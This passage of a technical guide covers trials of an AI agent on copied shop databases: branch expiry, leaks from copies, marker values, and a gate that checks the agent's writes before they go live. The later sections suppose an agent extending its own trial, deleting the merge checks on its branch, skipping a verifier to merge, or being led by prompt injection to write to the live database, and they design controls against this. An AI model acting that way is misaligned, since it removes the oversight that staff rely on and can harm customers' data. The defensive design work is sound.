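Neon's *Branch expiration* and Databricks' *Manage branches* describe nearly identical rules for services that share their technology. A user can set an expiry up to 30 days ahead. After it passes, a background process deletes the branch with its data and compute. The deletion is permanent, so reviewers who start late lose everything the agent did. Neither company states how soon after expiry the process acts, and the branch may accept writes until then. Branch expiry can therefore handle the fourth deadline, physical deletion, but not the first.

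Neon's web console preselects deletion after one day, but a branch created from the command line or by a program has no expiry unless the request includes one. Trials usually start from a script, so they don't get the one-day default, and the shop's script should require an end date for every branch it creates. Neon also doesn't support expiry together with two of its add-on services, Data API and Neon Auth.

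Lakebase users have a financial reason to set an expiry date on a branch, because Databricks charges for a branch without one as if it were a separate full-size database, however little the agent changed.

On both services, a branch can't have both an expiry and child branches. This complicates the safest way to remove secrets, in which the shop cleans one branch and then makes the trial's copy from it. Only the copy can expire, so the cleaned branch, which still contains real customers' records, has to be removed separately. Once the copy is gone, a scheduled job can delete the cleaned branch or give it an expiry.

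The shop also can't branch an expiring copy to try out different instructions or to freeze the data for the reviewers. To do either, it would have to remove the expiry first and remember to put it back.

### Temporary copies that become permanent

Both services let users postpone an expiry repeatedly, so the 30-day limit applies to each extension, not to the branch's total lifetime. Users can also remove the expiry. Resetting a branch to its parent's current data restarts the countdown at its original length. If the shop resets a 72-hour branch on Wednesday at 09:00, the branch lasts until Saturday at 09:00.

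Automatic renewal is the most likely reason a trial would last longer than needed. Gray and Cheriton noticed that a client that renews its leases in advance keeps renewing them while idle. Similarly, if a runtime extends the trial whenever the agent is still running, a stuck agent could keep a copy of the customer data from expiring for months.

Limits based on inactivity have a similar weakness. *Branch Lifecycle* describes how administrators of lakeFS, a system that keeps versions of stored files, can set a maximum age for branches, a maximum time without writes, or both. If both are set, lakeFS deletes a branch only after it has passed both limits. One of lakeFS's example policies sets the limits at seven days of age and three days of inactivity, so an agent that writes something every second day would keep its branch forever. For a trial, the maximum age should be the only limit.

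The agent must not be able to extend its own trial. On Lakebase, creating a branch and changing its expiry require the same permission, so an agent allowed to create branches can also make them permanent. The runtime should therefore create branches on the agent's behalf.

A named person can give the reviewers more time by keeping the data valid for another day and recording the reason, but the agent still may not write. If the agent needs more time, a new trial on a fresh copy is usually better, because the old copy drifts further from the live orders every day.

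### Expiry of single records

DynamoDB, Amazon's key-value store, can give each record an expiry time, after which the record becomes eligible for deletion. This seems to suit a shop that keeps trial data in a live table under names that begin with "trial:", but according to AWS's *Working with expired items and time to live (TTL)*, expired records continue to turn up in reads and writes until a background process deletes them. AWS says this process runs only when the table has capacity to spare. Dynobase's *Error* says the deletion typically happens within a few days.

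Every program that reads the table therefore has to ignore expired records, for example by filtering on the expiry field. A cache in front of the table can also return records after they expire, as Mahendranaga reported in *Amazon dax client not working as per TTL set on the item*. The reply quoted documentation, since revised, which said that a program could update an expired record and remove its expiry, so a late write could restore discarded work.

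Mistakes in the expiry field cause no error message. DynamoDB expects the expiry time as a number of seconds since 1970. Dynobase warns that DynamoDB ignores a time stored as text and reads a time in milliseconds as a date in the distant future. In both cases the record never expires. The shop should test this by creating a record with a short life and checking days later that it is gone.

The deletion can also cause a leak. DynamoDB can publish every change to a table, including expiry deletions, in a stream that other programs read and react to. Suppose the shop keeps loyalty points in DynamoDB, and a program emails customers whenever their points record disappears. If DynamoDB deletes 40 trial records on Saturday, two days after the trial ended, the program emails 40 customers to say that their points are gone.

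DynamoDB marks deletions caused by expiry, so the email program could skip them. But if DynamoDB replicates the table to other regions, the replicated deletions lack the mark. Using a separate table for the trial, with no program reading its stream, avoids the problem.

### A deadline in the middle of a promotion

The reviewers finish late, and the shop starts promoting at 16:55. At 17:00, when the trial data expire, 25 of the 40 corrections are live. If an expiry job then discards the rest, it may leave a complaint half promoted, with the refund row live but the payment gone. If the promotion ignores the deadline, a program that hangs at 16:59 could resume on Monday and promote rows that are a week old.

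It's safest to use the deadline to limit which complaints may start. A complaint that has started by 17:00 either finishes or rolls back completely. Any that hasn't started by then expires, even if a reviewer has just approved it.

To enforce this, the shop keeps a list of the complaints in the live database, where the agent can't reach it. Each complaint starts as "waiting". The promotion program may change "waiting" to "promoting" only before 17:00, by the database's clock, and the expiry job may change only "waiting" to "expired". The database lets just one of them change a given entry. If a complaint involves only order rows, the promotion program can update the list and the orders in the same transaction, so the deadline can't leave the update half done. If the program freezes before that transaction and resumes on Monday, it finds the complaint marked as expired and stops.

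Payments do have a halfway point, which is when the refund row is live with the status "approved, not yet paid". From then on, the shop is committed to the payment, and the payment's own deadline no longer applies. If the payment company's reply doesn't arrive, the status becomes "unknown" rather than "expired". Jarmak recommends putting these cases on hold until someone has compared the shop's records with the payment company's.

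The copy has to outlast all of this because someone may need it to finish or check a promotion, so the shop deletes it only on Friday. The deletion job should first confirm that no complaint is still in progress.

### Choosing the length

The longer a trial lasts, the more likely it is that someone changes a live order that the agent has also changed. Suppose each of the 40 orders has a 1% chance per day of changing in the live system, independently of the others. After d days, the chance that none of them has changed is

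P(none) = 0.99⁴⁰ᵈ

and the expected number of changed orders is 40 × (1 − 0.99ᵈ):

| Time since the copy | Expected changed orders | Chance that none has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.4 | 67% |
| 2 days | 0.8 | 45% |
| 3 days | 1.2 | 30% |
| 7 days | 2.7 | 6% |

The time runs from the base version to promotion, so it includes the review. If the shop promotes at 17:00 on Thursday instead of 09:00, the chance that nothing has changed falls from 30% to 26%.

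The 1% is a guess, and it may be too low for these orders, because customers who have complained tend to call again. At 3% a day, the shop should expect 3.5 changed orders after three days, with about a 3% chance of none. It can replace the guess by counting how many of the orders in last month's complaints the staff changed within three days.

Cutting the trial to a few hours just to avoid conflicts would be a mistake, because many changes are harmless and a reviewer can settle one or two real conflicts by hand.

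The trial writes must last long enough for reviewers to check them. If an address takes three minutes to check and a refund ten, the 40 corrections and 12 refunds take about four hours. A deadline two hours after the agent stops would make the reviewers rush or throw away good work. The working day from 09:00 to 17:00 leaves them some slack.

The shop could also run three one-day trials, each on a fresh copy and with its own review. At about 13 corrections a day, the agent would make the same 40 corrections in total, but the expected number of changed orders over all three trials would be 0.4, with a 67% chance of none. The staff would have to prepare three copies and hold three reviews. One-day trials also can't test complaints that take longer than a day, such as one where the agent has to handle a customer's Wednesday reply to a question from Monday.

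One day is probably enough for a first trial of simple corrections. Three days make sense if the complaints last that long. The shop should check which day the trial ends, because a 72-hour trial that starts on a Thursday ends on Sunday, when nobody may be there to review it.

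## Finding and stopping leaks from the copy

The shop has closed the network around the agent's machine and removed the live credentials from it. But the copied database runs on another machine, and a database server can start jobs, call web addresses and log in to other databases without a command from the agent. The schedules, addresses and passwords it uses are often stored in the database itself, so they are copied too. Other leaks go through something the shop didn't copy, such as a cache that the trial shares with the live system or a file where the agent keeps notes.

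### Jobs that start running in the copy

Suppose the shop's database emails customers with late orders at 02:00 every night. A copy made on Monday runs the same job, so on Tuesday each of these customers gets two emails. By Thursday the copy is also emailing people whose orders have since arrived, because it still holds Monday's data.

A *trigger*, a command that the database runs whenever a row changes, can cause a leak while the agent works. If a trigger in the live database calls the courier's URL after every change of address (a webhook), the copy will do the same when the agent corrects order 1041. The call bypasses the agent's outbox because the database server makes it.

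Supabase's *Restore to a new project* warns that restoring a hosted PostgreSQL database this way copies everything, including extensions that run scheduled jobs, send web requests or connect to outside data. The jobs start as soon as the restore finishes, and users can't exclude or pause them beforehand. To inspect the jobs first, users need a logical restore, a manual process that doesn't carry over the main encryption key, so stored secrets and encrypted columns are unreadable in the copy. This is inconvenient when moving a live system but mostly helps a trial, because a job that can't read its stored password can't use it to log in to other systems.

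Other products have safer defaults, according to Snowflake's *Cloning considerations*, the documentation of a data-warehouse service, and Odoo's *Neutralized database*, which covers business software with an online shop:

| Product | Machinery in the copy | What the product does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Supabase, full restore | scheduled jobs, web requests, outside connections | runs it immediately |
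| Snowflake, clone | scheduled tasks and alerts | suspends it |
| Snowflake, clone | pipes, which load new files into tables | pauses or stops it |
| Odoo, test database | planned actions, outgoing email, payments, deliveries, bank synchronisation | switches it off |

Odoo describes its list as incomplete, so a company that has added its own extensions still has to check them. Defaults also change. According to Snowflake's *Dynamic tables*, a cloned dynamic table (a table that Snowflake keeps up to date from a query) used to stay active if the original was active, but Snowflake has suspended such clones since a change in 2025.

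The usual sign of this kind of leak is activity while the agent is idle, such as duplicate emails or connection attempts from the copy's server. To prevent it, the shop should restore the copy with the server's own network closed, disable the machinery, and then allow connections only from the runtime. For the middle step in Odoo, Coopdevs' *Deactivate Mail Servers And Cron Jobs*, a page from the cooperative's handbook, gives three database commands that switch off outgoing mail, incoming mail and scheduled jobs.

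The shop shouldn't disable every trigger. If a trigger recalculates an order's total, the agent's work will be wrong without it. Triggers that change only copied tables can stay on. It's better to switch off scheduled jobs, even those that change only the copy, because a nightly clean-up would mix its changes with the agent's and make Thursday's review harder.

### References that still lead to the originals

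A copied row may link to a file that wasn't copied. Each order, for example, might include a link to its invoice in cloud storage. Unless someone changes the links, an agent that replaces an invoice during the trial replaces the live one. In Snowflake, cloning an external stage (a named connection to a storage bucket) doesn't clone the bucket, so both stages refer to the same files.

*Foreign tables* are harder to notice because they look like ordinary tables. Their rows are in another database, and the server forwards each query there, sometimes logging in with a password stored in the copy. The agent could then update live loyalty points through a table in the copy, even though it has no live credentials and its machine has no route to the live database. The shop should list all foreign tables in the copy and delete them or replace them with ordinary copied tables.

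Like stored procedures, views may contain the live database's full name. In *Part 2* of a series on Snowflake clones, Tangudu shows a query on a cloned view that fails because the view still refers to the production database. The failure is helpful because the error message names the missing table. If the account running the query had access to production, the view would return live data without an error. The fix is to search all definitions, including those of functions and scheduled tasks, for the live name and change it.

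A cloned Snowflake pipe can load duplicate rows into the live table if its definition still includes that table's full name. When a new file arrives in storage, Snowflake notifies every pipe that watches that location, so the original pipe and the clone both load the file into the live table. Snowflake stops cloned pipes by default, but someone may restart one to make the trial more realistic.

Copying more at once avoids some of these references. Snowflake's *Clone dynamic tables* explains that a dynamic table cloned alone still takes its data from the original tables, whereas cloning the whole database copies those tables with it. Similarly, a foreign key, a column that links a row to one in another table, leads to the cloned table if both tables are in the cloned database or schema, and to the original if they are in different databases.

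The shop can also refuse to start a trial while such references remain. Snowflake's *Replication considerations* describes a similar check for copies that Snowflake keeps in other accounts. If an object in the copy refers to something outside it, the update can stop with an error that lists each missing object and whatever refers to it. A script that produces the same list for the shop's copy would find many of these leaks before Monday.

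### Links in a BranchFS folder

A *symbolic link* is a small file that contains the path of another file, and a program that opens the link gets the other file. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that in BranchFS, a link with an absolute path (one that starts from the top of the file system) can lead out of the branch to an unbranched file. Suppose the shop's folder of reply templates contains such a link, called footer.txt, to a footer in another folder that the website also uses. When the agent edits footer.txt in its branch, it changes the live footer. BranchFS doesn't record this change, so the review won't show it and abandoning the branch won't undo it.

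Where an absolute link leads depends on the branch's path. If the runtime attaches the branch at the templates folder's usual path, absolute links within that folder lead to the branch, and only links to other folders remain dangerous. If the branch has a new path, even absolute links between two templates lead to the live files.

Before the trial, someone should list all symbolic links in the branch and follow each to its final target. The shop can replace any that lead outside the branch with copies of the files. Running the agent in a container that has the branch but none of the live folders is safer still, because a missed link then causes an error. Such a container would also have protected the developer whose assistant deleted live files through links in copied folders.

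*Hard links*, which give one file two names, make the trial behave differently from the live system. When the agent edits the file under one name, BranchFS copies it into the change layer and breaks the link, so the other name still leads to the old text. Nothing leaks, but on the live system both names would show the edit.

Abandoning a BranchFS branch also doesn't undo network traffic, messages to other programs on the same machine, or commands to devices. If the agent's code tells a live print program to print 40 address labels, the labels stay printed. Wang and Zheng propose holding such actions until the commit, but have not built this.

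### Services that the trial shares with the live system

A *cache* keeps recent answers in fast memory so programs don't have to query the database each time. Suppose the shop's order program stores addresses in a cache under names such as "order:1041", and the trial runs a second copy of that program with the same cache. After the agent's correction, the cache contains 3 Station Road. The warehouse program reads this unapproved address from the cache and prints it on a label, although the live database still has the old one. Live data can also reach the trial through the cache, so that the agent sees today's data among Monday's orders.

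Search indexes and queues have the same weakness. A trial program that updates the live search index can make a complaint look closed when staff search for it, and one that uses the live queue can send the warehouse a job. A leak shows up as a value in the shared service that the live database doesn't contain. Each trial should have its own cache, index and queues, and the cache should start empty.

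A copied table may also keep taking its numbers from the live table's counter, as a copy in a separate schema can. In Snowflake, this happens if the user clones only the table. Cloning the database or schema that contains both the table and its counter copies the counter too. One command gives the cloned table its own counter.

A trial can also slow the live system without changing any data. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that creates temporary environments for training coding agents. The team first used a hosted product whose default limits applied to the whole account, including 30 calls per second for stopping sessions. When two kinds of training work ended their sessions at the same time, stop calls, including retries, reached about 117 per second, and some of the agents' tasks timed out. In the shop, the trial and the live customer chat may share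 an account with the company that runs the language model, so a busy trial could cause "too many requests" errors for real customers. A separate account or limit for the trial prevents this.

Amazon's team later built its own service on a shared group of machines. One evaluation sent requests as fast as it could and overloaded the service that approves new programs, which disrupted other teams' jobs. The team then limited the request rate and ran three instances of the approval service instead of one. But the limit applies to each job separately, so jobs can still cause an overload if many start together. A large expansion also used up network addresses that other machines needed.

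Such effects are leaks too, but a shop can hardly eliminate them if its copy shares storage with the live database. It can set a limit in advance, for instance that the live checkout may be at most 5% slower than in the same hour of the previous week, and pause the trial if the slowdown exceeds it.

### Reads that change something

Ordinary database reads leave the data unchanged, but some other reads change or delete what they return. Mail is a common example. A program that collects customers' complaints from a mailbox typically asks for unread messages, then marks them as read or deletes them. If the copy includes this program's settings, the copy may collect a complaint before the live system does. The live system then never receives the complaint, and the customer gets no answer. This is presumably one reason the Coopdevs commands switch off incoming mail as well as outgoing mail.

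An older version of Neon's documentation describes a similar fault in *logical replication*, in which one database, the publisher, sends its changes to another, the subscriber. The publisher tracks how much it has sent with a marker called a replication slot. When users branched a subscriber, Neon copied the subscription too. The original and the branch then tried to use the same slot, which could produce "slot already used" errors. If the original's compute had shut down from inactivity, the branch could take over the subscription. The publisher then sent its changes to the branch, leaving a gap in the original's data.

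For the shop, this could mean that a supplier's stock changes on Tuesday night reach the copy but never the live database. Neon now removes subscriptions from a new branch before its compute starts, but someone who copies a whole PostgreSQL server by other means still has to remove them. The three commands in the older documentation disable the copied subscription, detach it from its slot and delete it. The order matters because deleting a subscription that is still attached makes PostgreSQL delete the publisher's slot as well, which would break live replication.

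Sign-in tokens can fail in the same way. Some services replace a program's long-lived token every time the program uses it and reject the old one. If the copy includes the token for the shop's bank connection and a copied job uses it, the bank issues a new token to the copy, and the live program can no longer log in. Single-use codes, such as those for gift vouchers or password resets, stop working for the customer once the trial redeems them with a live service.

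Signs of a leak appear in the live system as unexplained logouts, rejected codes or an unusually quiet mailbox. The agent may have done nothing wrong, so its log won't help much. The shop should remove live tokens and codes from the copy, as it does with other secrets, and fill a separate mailbox with copies of real complaints. Before adding any tool described as "read-only", someone should check whether two identical reads give the same result and whether another program can still read the item afterwards.

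### What the agent carries away

Many agents keep notes between conversations. On Tuesday the agent might write that it has refunded £30 for order 1072. If the shop rejects that refund on Thursday and deletes the copy, the note may survive in a separate memory file. The following week, the customer complains again. The agent now works for another department but can still read the note, so it wrongly tells her that she has been refunded.

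*VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a system that keeps rejected attempts out of its agents' active memories. The agents search for patterns that predict share prices, and normally wait for feedback after each round. To save time, VST predicts the advice they would receive over the next few rounds and lets them work from that prediction in a scratch namespace. The namespace holds their results, the evaluators' reports and any proposed changes to the agents' stored skills. None of this enters the main databases or the active memories until it has passed four checks. If a check fails, VST deletes the namespace and continues from the last accepted state.

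VST keeps an audit record of the failed attempt, marked as rolled back, but bars it from active memory and from use as an example of good work when training the prediction model. For the shop, this would mean keeping the agent's notes in the copy with the orders, deleting both together, and storing a log of the trial where reviewers can read it but agents can't.

VST uses a gateway to control these records instead of relying on the agents to handle them correctly. Each message between agents carries a label that distinguishes predictions from observed results, and the gateway checks the label before saving the message. It rejects any prediction addressed to an evaluator, so the evaluators can't learn what they are expected to conclude. Similarly, the shop's runtime could add the trial's number to every note, and the memory store could return notes with that number only to an agent in the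 same trial.

The separation is incomplete, partly by design. VST trains its prediction model on failed attempts, as negative examples, so a deleted attempt can still influence later work. That is sensible in a research system, but the shop can't delete one customer's complaint from a trained model the way it can delete a note. It should exclude trial records from training by default and check whether the company that runs the language model may train on them.

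Li and colleagues call the rollback "best-effort" because it covers only the stores that VST tracks and they haven't proved that it handles arbitrary side effects. If an agent wrote a note to an untracked file, the note would survive the rollback. The team also hasn't stress-tested the separation.

False lessons are harder to find than false facts. If every simulated refund succeeds immediately, the agent may note that refunds never fail. That note contains no order number or customer name, so a search for trial data won't find it. For a first trial, the shop should discard all the agent's notes and let staff write down anything worth keeping.

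### Trial output that people take for fact

In June 2021 the streaming service HBO Max sent an integration-test email to real subscribers. Such an email may only puzzle people, but a realistic trial produces messages and figures that they might act on. If the shop's weekly report adds up refunds from every database it can reach, including the copy, it will include 12 refunds that nobody has paid. A clerk who opens the copy's order screen by mistake may read a customer the new address that the agent entered there.

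Odoo puts a red banner at the top of the screen in test databases so people know at once that they are in one. Odoo also prevents search engines from listing the copied website, because a customer who found the copy could place an order that nobody would ship.

A banner doesn't help someone who reads an exported spreadsheet or a chat message. Every exported file should have the trial's number in its name and also in a column next to the data, so that the number stays with any rows someone copies. Report programs should have access to the copy only for reports about the trial. If a figure looks wrong, staff can trace it quickly by searching for the trial's number.

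### Running the set-up without the agent

In the simplest leak test, the shop makes the copy, starts everything except the agent (the runtime, the outbox and any copied programs), and leaves it alone. Any outside effect must then come from the set-up. The test should last at least a full day so that nightly jobs run, and someone should start weekly and monthly jobs by hand.

During the run, the shop records every connection the copy's server attempts, including those the network refuses. A refused attempt is evidence that the clean-up missed a job or reference. The staff also check the outbox, which should be empty, and list the rows that have changed in the copy.

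Yan and colleagues use a similar control in training. Before giving an agent a programming task, they run the task's tests on an empty solution, which should fail. They removed two tasks where the empty solution passed, because agents could have earned credit on them for doing nothing. A no-agent run can likewise show that some changes in the copy are not the agent's work.

Someone also has to test whether the barriers actually work. Amazon's team checked the six environments labeled as blocking outbound traffic and found that all of them could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the block. The software now rejects the label unless it also installs the block.

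After fixing a leak, the shop should repeat a few ordinary tasks, because the fix may change the trial's results. When Yan and colleagues tested 500 known solutions to programming tasks, 11 got a different verdict with outbound traffic blocked. The shop's agent may likewise fail a task only because someone has disabled a trigger it needs.

### Planting marker values

A *marker value* is a made-up value that exists only in the copy. If it turns up anywhere else, something has leaked. The shop plants the markers after making the copy, and uses a different one for each path it wants to test:

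| Marker | Where the shop plants it | What could reveal a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Orla Quennevane-4417" | a customer record | live databases, search indexes, caches and logs |
| An email address at a domain the shop owns | the same record | a message that arrives there |
| A link to an unused page on the shop's server | an order note | the server's log, if any program opens the link |
| A refund of £613.47 | the refunds table | the accounts and weekly reports |
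| An invented delivery preference | a complaint that the agent reads | the agent's memory outside the trial |

The email address is particularly useful because it works even if the shop doesn't know which program sent the message. If the copy's mail is supposed to go to the outbox, nothing should ever arrive at the address.

A marker can't reveal a leak until a program handles it, so the shop first runs the tasks that would spread the markers. The agent corrects the marked customer's address, refunds her order and closes her complaint. The staff search the live systems for the markers both during the run and afterwards, since a cache may drop an entry within minutes. They have to keep the list of markers somewhere the search doesn't cover, so that the search doesn't find the list itself.

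A text search misses values that a program has encrypted, shortened or added to a total. An unusual amount such as £613.47 can reveal a leak in reports that list single refunds, but a monthly total would hide it. To find leaks into totals, a tester can use a much larger amount, such as £9 million, and check whether any live total jumps. This is safe only if the payment path is certain to be closed.

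The reverse test finds live data entering the trial. The copy should contain nothing newer than Monday at 09:00 except the trial's own changes. If the agent's tools return an order that a customer placed on Tuesday, some view, cache or foreign table still exposes live data. The shop doesn't need to plant anything, because customers keep placing new orders.

### Comparing live data before and after

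A leak may also change live data without carrying a marker. To look for such leaks, the shop starts with data that normally don't change, such as orders it closed more than a year ago. Before the run, it computes a *checksum* for these rows, a short code that changes if any of them does, and it computes the code again afterward. This is easier than comparing the whole live database before and after the trial, which would produce thousands of differences, nearly all from customers and staff.

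For data that change all the time, the database's log can show which account made each change, and any change by a trial account is a leak. This method misses leaks that go through a live program. For example, if the trial puts a job in the warehouse's queue, the warehouse program carries it out under its own account, so the change looks normal.

Counts can help reveal a leak. Suppose the live order counter rises by 142 in a day while 139 new orders appear in the table. Abandoned checkouts also use up numbers, so three missing numbers are weak evidence of a leak. But if someone creates 500 test orders in the copy and the trial shares the live counter, the gap will be about 500 larger than usual. The same approach works for other noisy measurements, such as emails sent or jobs in a queue. The shop first measures an ordinary day, then has the trial repeat one action far more times than normal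 traffic could explain.

### Stopping the trial halfway

Leaks are also likely when something interrupts the trial, because the program that should clean up may have stopped too. In Amazon's tests, each system started creating 300 environments and was sent cancellations at random moments within ten seconds. OpenSandbox, an open-source system, left environments running after 191 of 215 cancelled requests. Amazon's own system and another open-source one left none. The test let environments run for four hours instead of OpenSandbox's default of ten minutes, so most of the leftovers would disappear sooner in normal use. Amazon also tuned its own system more than the others.

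The paper describes three ways an environment can be left behind. A caller may give up after the server has accepted its request, so the environment starts with no caller waiting for it. The server may create the environment but report an error, so the caller doesn't try to delete it. Or the delete request may fail, or the reply to it may get lost. Amazon's system therefore handles the clean-up even after the caller has gone. It gives each request a unique code, checks the code before deleting anything, and repeats the delete request until the server confirms the deletion.

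For its own test, the shop stops the runtime without warning at different moments: while it is making the copy, in the middle of a database write, just after it has put a refund in the outbox, and during the clean-up. After each stop, someone lists what remains:

- processes and open database connections
- branches, temporary files and cloud machines
- locks, queued jobs and outbox entries
- the agent's credentials, and whether they still work
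- notes in the agent's memory

Some leftovers are intentional, such as the waiting outbox entries. The others should disappear automatically by a known deadline. If everything the trial creates carries the trial's number, the shop can schedule a single daily search to find leftovers. Yan and colleagues don't run such a search and acknowledge that their method covers only the failures they know about.

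An operating system can stop a whole group of processes at once, but Wang and Zheng point out that a process can leave its group and keep running. On Linux, control groups reliably stop all the processes, though they need some setup. Deleting the container or the machine is simpler if neither needs to be kept.

### What a clean result doesn't prove

Suppose the shop stops the trial 20 times and finds nothing left behind. If each stop has the same chance p of causing a leak, independently of the others, the largest p that would still produce n clean results at least 5% of the time is

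p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 14% for 20 stops and about 1% for 300. Twenty clean results therefore rule out a fault that appears in half of all interruptions, but not one that appears in a tenth of them. The formula also assumes that real interruptions happen at similar moments to the tested ones.

The searches and comparisons cover only the places that somebody thought to include. Amazon's system, for example, can reuse an environment after comparing its files, installed packages, processes and other settings with a recorded starting state, but it misses any change outside that record. Results also vary with the type of work, so a shop that has tested only address corrections has learned little about leaks from refunds. In one set of programming tasks, 8 of 64,199 checks (about 0.01%) found that a fresh environment was needed, compared with 23.7% in another set.

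The tests also don't cover what the agent may do later, such as calling a stored procedure that no test task used or writing a note in a new place. The shop should keep the markers and the connection log throughout the real trial and have someone check both every day. It should repeat the leak tests, like the access check, after adding a tool. It should also repeat the leak tests after changing how it makes the copy or updating the database software, since an update can change which copied jobs start by themselves.

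## Checking the trial's writes before promotion

On Thursday at 09:00 the agent loses its permission to write, and the shop has until 17:00 to decide what to do with 52 rows and 12 waiting payments. Its promotion gate has six steps:

1. Freeze the change set so that it stays the same during the checks.
2. Compute how it differs from the base version.
3. Run fixed rules on each change.
4. Apply all the changes together to a copy and test the result.
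5. Ask a person where the rules and tests can't settle the matter.
6. Record the decision.

Quick checks come before slow ones. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that in data systems, nothing should fail at a later stage if it could have failed at an earlier one. A rule can reject a £3,000 refund in milliseconds, while a reviewer might spend ten minutes on it.

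### Freezing, comparing and running fixed rules

Raising the fencing number stops the agent from writing to the copy, but a clerk with access could still edit a row by mistake. The shop therefore makes the copy read-only for everyone and computes a checksum over the changed rows and the outbox entries.

The check compares the copy with Monday's base version, because a comparison with Thursday's live orders would attribute three days of ordinary business to the agent. The shop deals with any changes made to live orders since Monday separately, when it merges the writes.

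Each difference should have a matching tool call in the runtime's log. *Skill Issues* (2026), a paper on agents that use the data platform Bauplan, treats this mapping from calls to data changes as crucial for verification. If a changed row has no matching call, a trigger or a copied job may have changed it. The comparison shows only the net result, so a call with no changed row may mean that the database lost a write, or simply that the agent later reversed it.

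The fixed rules might be:

- The agent may change delivery addresses and order statuses, and may add refund rows.
- It may delete an order only if no payment belongs to it.
- No refund may exceed the amount the customer paid for the order.
- The trial may change at most 60 orders and request at most 20 refunds.

If one refund breaks a rule, only that complaint fails the check. If the trial exceeds one of the totals, the shop should hold the whole set, because changing 400 orders when the shop expected 40 suggests a fault that may have affected every row.

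### Who may apply the changes

These checks work only if the agent can't bypass them. An agent with a credential for the live database could write to it before the gate runs. A customer could also make the agent do this by hiding instructions in a complaint, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The program that applies the changes therefore needs its own credential, which the agent can't access.

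GitHub uses this separation in Agentic Workflows, its service for running agents on code repositories. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to write where it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it has. While the agent runs, it can read the repository but can only stage updates. After it exits, fixed checks filter the staged updates. They drop any kind of update the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests (proposals to change code) per run, and remove secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. Separate jobs with write permission then apply the remaining updates. According to GitHub, even a fully compromised agent can't modify the repository directly.

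A person doesn't necessarily look at every update. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that some workflows publish content or merge pull requests automatically, depending on how their authors set them up. Anyone who adopts such a service for its safety should check which outputs wait for approval.

In the shop, the applier can be a short program that reads a list of order numbers, columns, old values and new values. It must not run database commands that the agent wrote or follow instructions in a text field. Otherwise the agent would be using the live credential indirectly.

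The agent must also be unable to edit the rules. In lakeFS, the versioned file store from the section on expiry, administrators can attach checks called hooks to a merge. According to lakeFS, the system reads the files that define these hooks from the branch being merged. An agent with write access to the folder holding these files on its own branch could therefore delete the check meant to stop it. The shop should block the agent from the folder and confirm before each merge that the folder's contents match those on the main branch.

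### Write, audit, publish

Data engineers already called the basic sequence *write-audit-publish*. A job writes new data where ordinary readers don't see it, a check runs on it there, and a single step then makes it visible to them.

In an example from *Branching and Tagging*, part of the documentation for Apache Iceberg, a widely used format for large tables, an administrator creates an audit branch with a lifetime of seven days. A job writes to this branch, and a validation program checks the result. The main branch then "fast-forwards", so that it points to the state on the audit branch.

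Iceberg has a session setting that sends a job's writes to the audit branch but doesn't confine them there. An Iceberg issue reproduced by Good First Issue (2026) reports that a branch named in the command now takes priority over the setting, contrary to the documentation. An agent that writes its own commands could probably use this to write elsewhere, unless its permissions prevent it. In a proposal for two of its data jobs, Wikimedia names the branch in every query instead of relying on the setting. This keeps the jobs' reads on the branch too, which is necessary because one step has to read what an earlier step in the same run wrote.

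lakeFS runs the audit in hooks, and it aborts a merge if any hook that runs beforehand fails. It waits for its built-in scripts and for calls to a web address to finish. But if a hook starts a job in Airflow, a separate scheduling program, lakeFS stops waiting as soon as Airflow accepts the job, so a check that fails later can't prevent the merge. A hook that fails after the merge doesn't undo it.

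Iceberg's guarantees cover one table at a time. The shop's refunds involve at least two tables, so a report that ran between updates could count a refund for an order that still looked unpaid. Bauplan, a company that runs a data platform on top of Iceberg, combines changes to many tables into one merge. Its staff have written several papers since 2025 on using this for agents, so most of the evidence on how well it works comes from the company.

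In Bauplan's design, each run opens a temporary branch, writes its tables and runs the tests there, and merges only if nothing fails. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, add a *verifier*, a function written by the data's owner that takes a branch and returns true or false. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program from an untrusted source must come with evidence that it meets conditions the recipient set in advance. If the evidence is hard to fake, the recipient doesn't have to trust the source.

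Tagliabue and Greco tried this by asking agents to repair a data job that they had deliberately broken with incompatible software packages. Success rates varied greatly between models, but the failures didn't disrupt the platform. The paper presents this as a proof of concept, not a benchmark. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025) adds a human review after the verifier. The platform checks the minimum criteria, then an engineer reviews the branch and merges it. Removing the agent's permission to merge into the main branch makes this review compulsory. An agent that kept this permission might write a script that runs the job, skips the verifier and merges.

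Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GitLake*, also found a way around their own design using Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for states that break a rule. Suppose a run updates one table and fails before it updates the next. Bauplan keeps the failed branch so that engineers can investigate. Another agent can start a new branch from it and later merge the new branch into the main branch, which then has one new table and one old one. They do not settle on a fix, because banning branches of branches would also remove a useful feature.

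The shop could make a similar mistake with the second copy from Tuesday, which it took from the first copy to try different instructions. Even if the reviewers reject the new address on order 1041 in the first copy, the second copy still contains it. Comparing the second copy with the first wouldn't show the address, because both have it, so the gate should compare every copy with Monday's base version, however many copies lie between them.

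### Testing the state that the changes produce

Some errors can be found only by checking several rows together. Suppose a customer paid £50 for order 1088, and a clerk refunded £15 the week before the trial. On Tuesday the agent refunds £20 because the parcel came late. On Wednesday it refunds another £25 for a broken lamp, which brings the total to £60, more than the customer paid. The agent starts a new conversation for each complaint, so it may not know about Tuesday's refund.

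| Agent's refund | Amount | Total if the gate checks it alone against the base | Total with all the agent's refunds applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, late parcel | £20 | £35 | £35 |
| Wednesday, broken lamp | £25 | £40 | £60 |

Both refunds are below £50, so both pass the fixed rule. They would also pass a stricter rule that adds the clerk's £15 but compares each refund separately with Monday's data. The error becomes visible only after the gate has applied both refunds to a copy and tested a condition on the result. For every order o,

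Σ refunds(o) ≤ paid(o)

and here 15 + 20 + 25 = 60, which is more than 50. Such a condition, which must hold in every acceptable state of the data, is an *invariant*. The shop would want others, such as that each new refund row has exactly one payment in the outbox for the same amount, and that no complaint is closed while its refund is missing. Cordon, the system from the section on outside actions, also validates a task as a whole for this reason.

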